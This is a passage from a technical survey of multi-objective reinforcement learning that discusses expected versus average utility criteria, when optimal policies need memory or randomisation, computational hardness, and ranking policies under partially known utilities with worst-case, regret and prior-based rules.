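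Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company cannot keep everyone safe and needs more workers or better protection, which it might not notice if it looked only at ESR or per-step utility. We can confirm the conclusion about safety without any learning. Dividing a worker's dose by (1 − skill) gives the toxicity of the task, so these adjusted doses add up to 105 every day and 3,150 every month. If all three workers received the monthly limit of 400, the adjusted doses would add up to only 400 × (4 + 2.5 + 1.25) = 3,100. So no schedule keeps all three expected doses within the limit.

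The criteria may not have caused the differences between the policies. A rotation that gives everyone the same dose leaves each worker at about 406, just over the limit, and scores about 1.4 out of 3 on the monthly utility function. Giving worker 3 the most toxic task every day, with worker 1 on task 2 and worker 2 on task 3, scores nearly 2. The noise largely averages out over a month, so this fixed assignment scores higher than the rotation under ESR as well as SER. The ESR algorithm therefore seems to have settled on a balanced policy that isn't the best one under ESR.

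The combined policy has a similar problem. Without noise, keeping each worker on the matching task scores 2.98 on the average daily utility and 1.92 on the monthly one, so the product of all three utilities is about 11. Sacrificing worker 3 every day gives 2, 1.98 and 1.98, with a product of about 8. Mertens and colleagues describe the experiment as an illustrative proof of concept, which seems the best way to read it. The sacrifice comes more from the shape of the utility function than from the criterion, because the curve is flat once a worker is far above the limit, so further exposure barely lowers utility.

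### Combining the two levels

Kim and colleagues had proposed a way to combine two of the timescales in June 2026. They score a policy by

g(E[f(**G**)]),

where f turns the return of each run into one or more utilities, and g combines the averages of those utilities into a single number. If f leaves the return unchanged, this is SER with utility function g. If g just adds up its inputs, it is ESR. If both functions are nonlinear, the user cares about individual runs and about the long-run averages as well.

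They also define a family of criteria that moves gradually from ESR to SER as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the inner function turns each entry x of the return into (xᵅ − 1)/α, which is close to log x when α is small and close to x − 1 when α is near 1. As α increases, the inner function becomes less curved and the outer function becomes more curved.

In the example with three actions, this family switches from one answer to the other at α = 0.5, where the inner function depends on the square root of each entry. The balanced action (4, 4) gives square roots of (2, 2). The even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives (3, 1) half the time and (1, 3) the other half, which also averages to (2, 2), so the two choices tie. The balanced action is best below 0.5, and the mix is best above it.

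Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. In a test where a taxi serves two groups of passengers, the ESR policy served both groups in every run, while the SER policy served only one group per run, chosen at random, so it was balanced only on average. As α increased, one-sided runs gradually replaced balanced ones. In a navigation task with three goals, the SER policy had higher average returns than the ESR policy but varied much more between runs, and an intermediate policy fell between them on both measures.

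A nonlinear g violates independence again, so the case for using one depends, as before, on the averages being nearly certain. The inner function f can have almost any smooth shape, but the algorithm needs g to be concave for the optimization to remain tractable. The product of utilities in the toxic exposure example fits the formula if we add the daily utility as an extra objective. But the monthly utility curve is S-shaped, so the required g is not concave and the algorithm does not cover this example.

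## If the utility function is known, does a best policy exist, and what must it remember?

Suppose the bus operator knows its exact utility function and whether it applies to average results (SER) or to each run (ESR). If there is only one objective, or if utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the operator can search only the policies that assign one action to each state, because one of these is best from every starting state. For other utility functions, the best policy may have to choose actions at random or remember part of the run, and sometimes there is no best policy.

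### Remembering the time

Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). There is one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A policy that always takes the same action has a value equal to that action's reward divided by 1 − γ, and none of these three policies dominates another.

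Now suppose the agent alternates between the first two actions, starting with the first. Its value is

**V** = (3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)).

Always taking the third action gives 1/(1 − γ) on both objectives. Alternating gives 3/(1 + γ) times as much on the first objective, which is more for every γ below 1. On the second it gives 3γ/(1 + γ) times as much, which is more only if γ > 0.5. With γ = 0.9, alternating gives (15.8, 14.2) and the third action gives (10, 10). So when γ > 0.5, a user who would choose the third action from the three simple policies can do better with a policy that remembers whether the current step is odd or even.

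This is awkward for standard algorithms, which usually store a value for each action in each state and pick the action with the highest value. With only one state, they always pick the same action. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé, 2026) says that existing table-based methods of this kind work only for problems that end. It proposes a framework for endless problems that also allows policies to change over time.

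Under SER, randomising can replace memory. If the agent tosses a fair coin between the first two actions at every step, its value at γ = 0.9 is (15, 15), which also dominates (10, 10). More generally, as in the single-objective proof, for any policy and starting state there is a memoryless policy with the same expected return, though it may have to randomise. A user who accepts randomised policies and cares about average returns therefore doesn't need memory to do as well as possible from that state.

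A policy may need little randomness. Roijers and colleagues report a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one objective to maximize and M others that must satisfy constraints. If the constraints can be met, a policy needs at most M random actions, and after some finite time it can use one fixed action for each state. A bus operator with a single constraint on average air quality would have to randomize at most once.

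All this assumes that every objective has the same discount factor. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) shows that if the discount factors differ, even a plain sum of the objectives may have no stationary policy that comes close to the best, even if the policy can choose actions at random. Suppose one action earns 2 on an objective with discount factor 0.5, and another earns 1 on an objective with discount factor 0.9. At step t, counting from zero, the first action adds 2 × 0.5ᵗ to the sum and the second adds 0.9ᵗ. The first action is better for two steps and worse from then on. Taking the first action for two steps and the second from then on gives 2 + 1 + 8.1 = 11.1, while no stationary policy gets more than 10.

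Some goals require unlimited memory. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) considers goals such as keeping the long-run average of a single run above a given level on every objective, with at least a given probability. A randomized memoryless policy can come as close to such a goal as we like, but may never reach it exactly. To reach it, the agent can follow one approximating policy for a while, then a closer one for longer, and so on forever. In practice, one of the approximating policies would probably be good enough.

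### Remembering the path

White also proposed a version of the Bellman equation for vectors. It works backwards from the end of the run. For each action, it adds the reward to the average of one undominated value from each possible next state, weighted by the transition probabilities. It does this for every combination of these values and keeps the results that no other result dominates. Many later papers refer to this equation, and at least one algorithm from 2022 is built on it.

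*A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that the equation is wrong for the policies White had in mind, which depend only on the current state and the time. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, so there are 64 such deterministic policies. Checking them all gives six undominated values from the first state. The equation gives thirteen, including seven that none of the 64 policies achieves.

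One of the seven is (30.0, −7.8). To obtain it, an agent in the first state at the third decision must take the first action if it was in the first state at the second decision, and the second action if it was in the second state. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time can't do this. The problem doesn't arise with one objective, because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

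Mifrani proves that the equation is correct if policies can also depend on past states. It is also correct for White's policies if every action has only one possible outcome, or if there are at most two decisions.

### Remembering the rewards

Under ESR, the agent may also need to know what it has already earned. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which utility is the smaller of the two totals. The agent reaches a state where it can earn (4, 4) or (0, 5), and its accrued reward is either (3, 3) or (5, 0):

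| Accrued reward | Utility after (4, 4) | Utility after (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 7 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 4 | 5 |

The agent should take (4, 4) in the first case and (0, 5) in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, this gives an expected utility of 6. Always taking (4, 4) gives 5.5, and no random choice that ignores the accrued reward does better.

Under SER, however, choosing between the two actions with a fair coin toss gives an average total of (6, 6), and therefore a utility of 6, without using the accrued reward. So memory is needed in this example only if utility applies to each run or if choosing at random is unacceptable.

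Kim and colleagues make the same point with their three-action problem, where utility is log(xy) and the balanced action (4, 4) is best under ESR. The first step in that problem earns nothing. If it earned (2, 0) instead, the totals would be (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). Their products are 11, 24 and 27, so the best action would be the one that earns (1, 9).

There is a standard repair. We add the accrued reward and the time to the state, and pay the agent at each step for the change in utility. Let **c**ₜ be the accrued reward before step t, with discounting included, so that **c**₀ = **0** and **c**ₜ₊₁ = **c**ₜ + γᵗ**r**ₜ. The payment at step t is

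u(**c**ₜ + γᵗ**r**ₜ) − u(**c**ₜ).

When we add up the scalar rewards over a run, without discounting them again, the intermediate terms cancel and leave u(**G**) − u(**0**). Since u(**0**) is the same for every policy, maximizing the expected total reward is the same as maximizing ESR, and ordinary single-objective methods apply.

In the example above, an agent that has accrued (3, 3) receives a scalar reward of 4 for taking (4, 4) and 0 for taking (0, 5). An agent that has accrued (5, 0) has a utility of 0 so far, and receives 4 for taking (4, 4) and 5 for taking (0, 5). In both cases, the agent can choose correctly from these scalar rewards alone. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier method that gives the whole utility as a reward at the end of the run. Rewarding each change in utility gives a learning agent feedback during the run, which should make learning easier. If utility is a weighted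 sum, the scalar reward doesn't depend on the accrued reward vector, so the state doesn't need to include that vector.

Because the enlarged problem has a single objective, its best policy does not need to randomize. Under SER, by contrast, randomizing can make memory unnecessary.

Adding the accrued reward to the state can greatly increase the number of states. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and there is no discounting, the accrued reward after 20 steps can take 201² = 40,401 values with two objectives and about 8 million with three. Each of these values can combine with each of the original states. Discounting can increase the number of values further because the order of the rewards then affects the total. With rewards of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.5, there are over a million possible totals after 20 steps with just one objective. Kim and colleagues treat the enlarged state space as continuous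 in general.

An agent can round the accrued reward or feed it into a neural network instead of listing every value. This is probably harmless if utility changes gradually, but near a threshold in the utility function, a small rounding error can lead to the wrong action.

### Does a best policy exist?

Rodriguez-Soto gives a very small example of an increasing utility function without a best policy under SER. The agent acts once and earns (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its utility is

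u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x > 0.

This user cares more about the second objective but does not want to neglect the first completely. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its average result is (p, 1 − p). For every positive p, the utility is 2 − p/2, which rises as p shrinks. At p = 0, however, the bonus disappears and the utility falls to 1. Policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to a utility of 2, but none reaches it.

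The Pareto front doesn't help here. Every policy in this problem is on the front, but none of them is best for this user.

The bus operator could face a similar problem. If the licence requires average clean air of at least 8, the best mixture runs B two thirds of the time and C otherwise. If it requires *more* than 8, the operator would lose the licence with that mixture. It then has to run B less than two thirds of the time, but it can always improve the mixture by moving closer to two thirds, so no best mixture exists.

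The practical loss is small. With p = 0.001, the user in Rodriguez-Soto's example gets 1.9995. As long as utility is bounded, then for any chosen distance, some policy gets that close to the upper limit. But an algorithm that searches for an exact optimum may never converge, and a tiny error near the limit can make the user lose the whole bonus.

Rodriguez-Soto proves that, under SER, if u is continuous, every state of a finite MDP has a best policy, and that this policy can be stationary if it may choose actions at random. A best policy exists because the values attainable from a given state form a closed and bounded region, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a region. Continuity is not necessary, however. With the licence that requires at least 8, utility jumps at 8, but a best policy still exists because the policy at the limit keeps the licence.

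One of his examples without a best policy under ESR has one state, a discount factor of 0.1, and two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1000). Utility is x + y if both totals are positive, and −1/(x + y) otherwise. The agent needs to take the first action at some point, but each delay reduces the utility lost by taking it. Taking it only at the first step gives a utility of 112.1, at the second 1,011.2, and at the third 1,101.1. Utility approaches 1,111.1 as the delay grows, but is negative if the agent never takes the first action. This utility function also has a jump.

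For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto shows that a continuous utility function again has a best policy that is stationary, provided that every return some policy can produce is also a possible return of some stationary policy. He conjectures that this condition holds but does not prove it.

Even with this assumption, the result does not hold. A counterexample has one state, two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), a discount factor of 0.5, and a utility equal to the smaller of the two discounted totals. Taking the first action once and the second from then on gives a return of (1, 1), because 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. No policy can get a utility above 1, because the two totals always add up to 2. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability p at each step has an expected utility of 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. The assumption is true here, since tossing a fair coin at each step can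 produce any sequence of actions, but expected utility also depends on how likely each return is.

If the agent can remember the run, a continuous utility function has a best policy under ESR even without the assumption. At any point in the run, the expected utility that the agent can still achieve has an upper limit. There are finitely many actions, so at least one keeps this limit unchanged on average. An agent that always takes such an action preserves the limit on average throughout the run. Discounting makes later rewards count for less and less, so the limit converges to the utility the agent actually gets. The agent's expected utility therefore equals the limit it started with.

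### One policy for every starting state

Rodriguez-Soto shows that the single-objective guarantee still holds under SER if utility is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as (x + 2y)³. Such a function ranks average results in the same order as the weighted sum, so the same policies are best under both. A policy that is best on average over the starting states is then also best from every state it can reach.

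Under ESR, he proves the guarantee only for affine utility functions (a weighted sum plus a constant). It can fail for other increasing functions, even with one objective. In his example, the agent earns 10 in the first state and moves to a second, where it chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. A total of 10 has utility 10, each further unit adds 19 up to a total of 20, and each unit after that adds 10. If a run begins in the second state, the certain 19 is better, with an expected utility of 181 against 155, because the gamble could leave the agent with only 10. If the agent arrives with 10 already earned, the gamble is better, with 300 against 290, because the total will be at least 20 either way.

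He gives a similar example with two objectives and utility x² + y². The first state has one action, which earns (1, 0) and leads to the second. There the agent can earn (0, 6) or (4, 4), and the run ends. The utilities are:

| Where the run begins | If the agent takes (0, 6) | If the agent takes (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 1² + 6² = 37 | 5² + 4² = 41 |
| Second state | 0² + 6² = 36 | 4² + 4² = 32 |

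Rodriguez-Soto concludes that no policy is best from both states. He calls a policy contradictory if it seems best at the start of the run but later takes actions that are worse according to the same utility function. Here, the policy of taking (4, 4) is contradictory. He warns that current algorithms will return such a policy without indicating the problem, because they evaluate a run only from its start. A designer who might have wanted to change the utility function then never learns that there was a reason to.

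But whether the agent should change its plan depends on whether the reward it has already earned still counts. An agent that reaches the second state from the first has earned (1, 0). If that reward still counts, the choice is still between 37 and 41, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. The figures 36 and 32 are for a different run, which starts in the second state with no earlier reward.

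A policy that remembers where the run began can take (4, 4) in one case and (0, 6) in the other, and is then best from both states. The accrued reward is enough to tell the two cases apart. The same is true of the example with 10 already earned. Remembering where the run began also removes the conflict in Rodriguez-Soto's SER example. His proofs consider only policies that act the same way in the second state however they reached it, and mixtures of those policies. These examples therefore show only that no *memoryless* policy is best from every state. Under ESR with a continuous utility function, a single policy is best from every enlarged state.

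The conflict is real if the user judges every moment only by the rewards still to come. For example, a new manager may take over the bus company halfway through the year and answer only for what happens afterwards. The old manager planned to take (4, 4), but the new one prefers (0, 6), and choosing it reduces the utility of the whole run from 41 to 37. The formula x² + y² does not specify whether past rewards still count, so the designer has to ask.

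### A conflict that memory of rewards does not cure

Under SER, a plan can come into conflict with itself even if the agent remembers every reward. Suppose utility is the smaller of the two average totals. A coin toss takes the agent to one of two states:

- In X, it can earn (4, 0) or (1, 1).
- In Y, it can earn (0, 4) or (1, 1).

The best plan is to take (4, 0) in X and (0, 4) in Y, which gives an average result of (2, 2) and a utility of 2. Taking (1, 1) in both states gives a utility of 1, and no other plan, deterministic or randomized, reaches 2.

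Now suppose the coin has landed and the agent is in X. If it applies the same utility function to the average result from here on, (4, 0) is worth 0 and (1, 1) is worth 1, so it would rather choose (1, 1) than follow the plan. The same happens in Y. The accrued reward is (0, 0) in both states, so adding it to the state changes nothing. (4, 0) is a good choice in X because the agent would have taken (0, 4) if the coin had landed the other way.

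A system that replans in every state would therefore take (1, 1) every time and get half the utility it could have had. To avoid this, it has to plan at the start and stick to that plan.

Whether the agent should stick to its plan depends on the number of runs. Over thousands of runs it should, because about half go through Y and the lopsided results balance out. If there is only one run, SER is the wrong criterion. Under ESR, (1, 1) is the better choice in both states, before and after the coin toss.

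The conflict also disappears if we treat the whole series of runs as one long run and carry the accrued totals from one run to the next. Suppose the totals before the last run are (40, 20) and the agent is in X. Taking (4, 0) leaves the smaller total at 20, while taking (1, 1) raises it to 21, so the agent should take (1, 1). This no longer deviates from the plan, because the plan now takes the totals into account. However, the enlarged state must track those totals across the whole series.

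### What the best policy costs to compute

The best policy can be hard to find even when the utility function is known. Chatterjee and colleagues use a chain in which the agent assigns each number to one of two objectives. If utility is the smaller of the two totals, the NP-complete subset sum problem arises again, because an agent that doesn't randomize can reach a utility of half the overall sum only if it can divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums.

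Under SER, the difficulty disappears if the agent tosses a coin for each number, because both average totals are then exactly half the sum. Randomising doesn't help under ESR, since a mixture of policies is never better than the best policy in it. The problem can still be solved quickly using the enlarged state if the numbers are small, because many assignments then lead to the same totals, so the hard cases involve large numbers.

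Under SER, the problem becomes hard again if policies must be simple. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) study deterministic policies with little memory because they are easy to implement. They show that deciding whether a deterministic, memoryless policy can achieve a given pair of average results is NP-complete.

If the policy may choose actions at random, the transition probabilities are known and u is concave, SER is easier to optimize. Let d(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s. The value is the sum of d(s, a)**R**(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in these frequencies. The constraints, which ensure that the agent enters each state as often as it acts there, are also linear. The problem is therefore to maximize a concave function subject to linear constraints, and efficient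 methods exist for this. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d(s, a′) over all actions a′. Kim and colleagues explain that the computation has to consider the whole policy at once because how much an action adds to utility depends on the average results of everything else the agent does.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from sample runs, and the curvature of u causes a further problem. Many algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and to choose a step they need the slope of the utility function at the policy's true average return. They only have an estimate of that average. Suppose utility is log x and the true average is 5, so the slope is 1/5 = 0.2. If the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the calculated slope is 0.25 or 0.167, which averages 0.208. The errors in the estimate cancel out,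 but the errors in the slope do not. (Under ESR, this problem does not arise, because the agent can calculate the utility of each run and average the results.)

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify this bias as the reason earlier methods of this type needed so much data. To come within ε of the best utility, those methods need a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for a single objective. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as much data, rather than the 100 times needed with a single objective.

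Ganesh and Aggarwal reach the single-objective rate by randomly varying the number of runs behind each estimate. The number is usually small and occasionally very large. The algorithm compares the slope calculated from all of these runs with the slope calculated from half of them, and weights the rare, large batches more heavily. On average, this gives the same result as using the largest batch every time, but takes far fewer runs. Ganesh and Aggarwal also prove that random batch sizes are unnecessary if the utility function is smooth enough, because the bias then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs and a standard algorithm achieves the same rate.

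Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended guarantees of this kind to problems with too many states to list, provided that a limited number of known features describe how the states change. The utility is a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. In each round, their algorithm estimates these frequencies, uses the slope of the utility function as a temporary reward, and improves the policy for that reward. It also adds a bonus for rarely visited situations to encourage exploration. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs if it collects fresh ones in every round. Reusing old runs reduces this to about 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on which policies the algorithm can represent.

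These guarantees do not cover every SER user. Lin and colleagues assume that utility is a sum of separate terms for each step, and that each slope depends on only one or a few of the frequencies. The logarithm of total punctuality satisfies neither condition, because its slope depends on everything the agent does during the run. A bus operator with this utility function could use Ganesh and Aggarwal's result as long as average punctuality stays safely above zero, but that result does not cover how the agent should explore a large problem.

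## How can policies be ranked when the utility function is partly known?

Few users can write down their utility function, but most know something about it. The bus operator might be sure that its utility is a weighted sum and that the weight on punctuality, w, is between 0.3 and 0.5, but not know w more precisely. This knowledge shrinks the set of admissible utilities, 𝒰, so more pairs of policies are ranked the same way by every function in it. In this section, utility applies to average results.

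### What all admissible utilities agree on

One policy is necessarily better than another if it has higher utility under every u in 𝒰. A policy is possibly best if, under at least one u in 𝒰, no other policy has higher utility. The possibly best policies therefore form the undominated set.

Each policy's utility is a straight line in w, so a policy that is ahead at both ends of the range is ahead everywhere in between:

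| Policy | Value | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | 4.4 | 6 |
| B | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 |
| C | (2, 10) | 7.6 | 6 |
| D | (4, 8) | 6.8 | 6 |
| E | (6, 5) | 5.3 | 5.5 |

B is necessarily better than A, D and E. This rules out A, although A would be the best choice if w were above 0.625. B and C can't be ranked against each other, because C is better at w = 0.3 and B is better at w = 0.5.

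Pareto dominance ranks only one of the ten pairs of policies, while knowing the range for w ranks eight. Three of these eight are the pairs among A, C and D, which tie at w = 0.5 and keep the same order at every lower weight. The two unranked pairs are B and C, and A and E. The order of A and E doesn't matter because B beats both.

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, study two relations of this kind. One alternative is necessarily at least as good as another if it is at least as good under all admissible utilities, and possibly at least as good if it is under at least one. The necessary relation is transitive but can leave pairs unranked. The possible relation holds for every pair in at least one direction, but it need not be transitive, because different comparisons can hold under different utilities. For example, A is possibly at least as good as C,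 because they tie at w = 0.5, and C is possibly at least as good as B, because C wins at w = 0.3, but A is never as good as B.

Before the user has told us anything, the necessary relation is just dominance. Each new piece of information can only add pairs to the necessary relation and remove pairs from the possible relation.

### Testing with linear programs

With two objectives, we can check both ends of the range of weights. With more objectives, the weights that fit the user's statements form a region with many corners, which is easier to check with a linear program. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) surveys methods of this kind. A user may say that one objective matters more than another, that it matters at least twice as much, or that its weight lies between two numbers, and each of these statements is a linear constraint on the weights. For motivation, the survey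 cites *Decision making with incomplete information* (Weber, 1987), among other works: complete information about preferences can be expensive, so it is worth finding out what the available information already supports.

Let W be the set of weights that satisfy all the constraints. To find out whether π is necessarily better than π′, we solve

minimize **w** · (**V**(π) − **V**(π′)) over all **w** in W.

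If the minimum is positive, π is necessarily better. For B against D, the quantity to minimize is 4w − 1, which is at least 0.2 in the operator's range. For B against C, it is 8w − 3, which runs from −0.6 to 1.

For π to be possibly best, a single weight vector has to work against all rivals at once. The program is

maximize δ over all **w** in W, subject to δ ≤ **w** · (**V**(π) − **V**(π′)) for every other policy π′.

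If the largest δ is at least 0, π is possibly best. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) shows that this test leads to a pair of dual linear programs. Solving the dual gives the mixture of the other policies with the largest guaranteed margin over π across all weights in W. Because the two programs have the same optimal value, apart from the sign, a policy is not possibly best exactly when some mixture of the others is necessarily better than it.

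Some natural statements about preferences, such as "cost is among the three most important attributes", give a region that is not convex. Salo and Hämäläinen mention a method that accepts such statements. One can still split the region into convex pieces and test each separately.

Greco and colleagues ask the user to compare a few alternatives directly instead of describing weights. They assume only that utility is a sum of non-decreasing curves, one for each objective. Because there are finitely many alternatives, only the heights of the curves at the scores that occur matter, so a linear program can treat these heights as its unknowns. The constraints are that no curve falls, that the worst possible scores have a total utility of 0 and the best a total of 1, and that every comparison the user has made holds. The program then minimizes the difference in utility between two alternatives,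 as before.

Suppose the operator says only that it would choose E over A. Since B dominates E, every admissible function also ranks B above A. We still can't rank A and C.

If the user has made a mistake, or if the objectives interact in a way that no sum of curves can represent, there may be no admissible function left. In that case, Greco and colleagues compute the smallest sets of statements the user could withdraw to restore consistency.

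### Rules that force a choice

The operator may have to choose between B and C before it can learn more about w. There are three common rules for this:

- Worst-case utility: choose the policy whose lowest utility over 𝒰 is highest.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy whose largest regret over 𝒰 is smallest. The regret of π under u is the highest utility that any available policy achieves under u, minus u(**V**(π)).
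- Expected utility under a prior: assign probabilities to the functions in 𝒰 and choose the policy with the highest average utility.

With a uniform prior over the range from 0.3 to 0.5, the three rules give:

| Policy | Worst-case utility | Maximum regret | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 7 | 0.6 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| D | 6 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| E | 5.3 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

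All three choose B. They often disagree in other problems, and there are objections to each of them.

#### Worst-case utility

This rule can accept a large loss under some weights for a small gain under others. Suppose nothing is known about w and there are two policies, with values (9, 4) and (5, 4.1). Their lowest utilities are 4 and 4.1, so the rule chooses the second policy. Compared with the first, its utility is 0.1 higher if only clean air counts and 4 lower if only punctuality counts.

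The choice also depends on where each scale starts. If we add 10 to both policies' clean air scores, the values become (9, 14) and (5, 14.1), the lowest utilities are 9 and 5, and the rule switches to the first policy, even though nothing about the buses has changed. Regret doesn't have this problem, because an amount added to every policy's score cancels out when we subtract one utility from another. Minimax regret chooses the first policy on either scale, because its maximum regret is 0.1 and the second policy's is 4.

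#### Regret and the list of alternatives

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the operator discovers a sixth policy, F, with value (0, 11.8). F is the best policy at w = 0.3, with a utility of 8.26. This raises B's maximum regret to 1.26, while C's stays at 1.0. F's maximum regret is 1.1 because it does badly at w = 0.5. Under the rule, the operator should now switch from B to C, even though it will not use F.

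This is defensible because F is a real opportunity, and choosing B gives up more of it than choosing C does. But it is odd for the order of B and C to depend on a policy that nobody will run. It is also a practical problem, since the operator can rely on the result only if it hasn't overlooked a policy like F.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a bound on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another set. For example, if B and E were the only policies, B would have no regret even if we knew nothing about w. But a good estimate of the weights stays useful when the options change.

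#### How to scale the utilities

Regret also compares differences in utility across functions, so the result depends on how we scale each function. Instead of making the weights add up to 1, the operator could measure utility in points of punctuality by dividing it by w. For any given w, this leaves the order of the policies unchanged. But B's maximum regret becomes 0.6/0.3 = 2, and C's becomes 1/0.5 = 2, so they tie. If the range of w started at 0.29 instead of 0.3, C would have the lower maximum regret on this scale, but B would still have the lower one on the original scale.

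If the objectives have a natural common unit, such as money, it makes sense to use it. Without one, a slightly lower maximum regret is probably not a strong reason to rank one policy above another.

#### Priors

When utility is a weighted sum, averaging it over a prior on the weights gives the same result as using the average weights. Under any prior, B is best if the average w is above 0.375 and C is best if it is below. The operator's uniform prior has an average w of 0.4, so B is best.

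One objection to averaging is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Choosing a uniform prior does not settle them, because they depend on which quantity the prior is uniform over. In the operator's range, a point of clean air is worth between 1 and 7/3 points of punctuality. If the prior is uniform over this exchange rate and utility is measured in points of punctuality, B and C have the same average utility.

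Averaging over a prior can also neglect unlikely users. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers training a model for many possible preferences, which it divides into two regions. If the harder region has a probability below one half, maximizing the average can favour a policy that neglects it, while a minimax rule selects one that protects it. Whether this neglect is a fault depends on what the probabilities mean. An operator who is 95% sure about its own trade-off may reasonably accept a bad result in the other 5% of cases, but such a result is harder to accept if the 5% are actual people.

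Salo and Hämäläinen find little guidance in the literature about which rule suits which decision. In simulations, rules based on central values tended to lose the least utility on average, but this result depended on assumptions such as uncorrelated alternatives. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend that groups agree on the rule in advance, because members may otherwise argue for whichever rule favours the alternative they already want.

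### Choosing a policy that is never best

The mining company in an earlier section dropped its third site because no prices made it the best. Suppose this site now yields 4.5 units of each mineral, so the three sites yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.5, 4.5). The prices still add up to 1, so the third site always earns 4.5, while at least one of the other two earns 5 or more. The third site is therefore still never the best.

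But if the company must choose before it knows the prices, the third site has the smallest maximum regret. Either of the first two could earn nothing while the other earns 10, which is a regret of 10. The third site always earns 4.5, so its regret is at most 5.5. It also has the highest worst-case utility. Maximizing expected utility would never select it under any prior, because one of the other sites earns more at the average prices.

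Choosing between the first two sites with a fair coin does better still, with an expected yield of (5, 5) and a maximum regret of 5. Solving the dual linear program gives this mixture, which earns 0.5 more on average than the third site at all prices. But after the coin flip, the company is committed to one mineral, and its regret could again be 10. If it can send half the equipment to each site, it gets (5, 5) for certain.

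This matters for algorithms that discard every policy outside a coverage set. Discarding them is safe if the user's utility function will be known when somebody picks a policy, because the coverage set then contains a best one. For weighted sums, it is also safe if the user accepts mixtures of policies. But if the user has to commit to a single deterministic policy while the weights are still uncertain, the algorithm may have discarded the one with the lowest regret. Salo and Hämäläinen make a similar point about a method that recommends the alternative most likely to be best. The method excludes alternatives that do reasonably well everywhere but are never best, and Salo and Hämäläinen call this a rather optimistic attitude to incomplete information.

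### Decision processes with imprecise rewards

The same questions arise when a problem has a single reward whose size is not known exactly. In 2009 Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to this case in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. In an imprecise-reward MDP, the reward function r can be any function that satisfies a set of linear constraints, which may come from experts or from the user's answers to questions. A policy's value is again the sum of d(s, a)r(s, a), so the unknown rewards act as weights and the discounted frequencies d(s, a) act as objectives.

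Weng shows that it can be enough to know the order of the rewards. Suppose every bus trip is late, acceptable or prompt, with unknown rewards x₁ < x₂ < x₃. The value of a policy is then

x₁N₁ + (x₂ − x₁)N₂ + (x₃ − x₂)N₃,

where N₁ is the expected discounted number of trips, N₂ the number that are at least acceptable, and N₃ the number that are prompt. N₁ is the same for all policies if there is one trip per step, and both differences are positive. A policy with more trips that are at least acceptable and more that are prompt is therefore necessarily better, whatever the rewards are.

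#### Why standard robust methods don't fit

Most of the large literature on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities uses the worst-case rule. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that these problems are hard in general but become manageable under rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case in each state can be chosen independently of the other states. Stationary policies are then sufficient, and a version of the Bellman equation holds.

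Unknown weights are different because they are the same in every state. Suppose one policy earns (4, 0) in the first state and (0, 4) in the second, and another earns (1, 1) in both. The totals are (4, 4) and (2, 2), so the first policy is necessarily better. But if an adversary could choose new weights in each state, it could count only the second objective in the first state and only the first objective in the second, and the first policy would score 0 while the other scored 2.

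#### How to compute minimax regret

The problem is to find the frequencies **d** that achieve

min over **d** of max over **r** and **g** of (**r**·**g** − **r**·**d**),

where **g** ranges over the frequencies of all other policies. We can think of this as a game in which an adversary answers our policy with the reward function and the rival policy that embarrass it most. The adversary's problem is the difficult part, because it multiplies two unknowns, **r** and **g**. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

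Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, make this easier with a simple observation: the adversary's rival policy is always best for the reward function it comes with. It must therefore belong to the undominated set. Once we have that set, we can solve a small linear program for each rival in it and take the worst result. The whole method alternates between two steps, and we can follow it with the bus operator's range:

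1. Start with B. The adversary answers with C at w = 0.3, a regret of 0.6.
2. The best reply to this one threat is C. The adversary answers with B at w = 0.5, a regret of 1.
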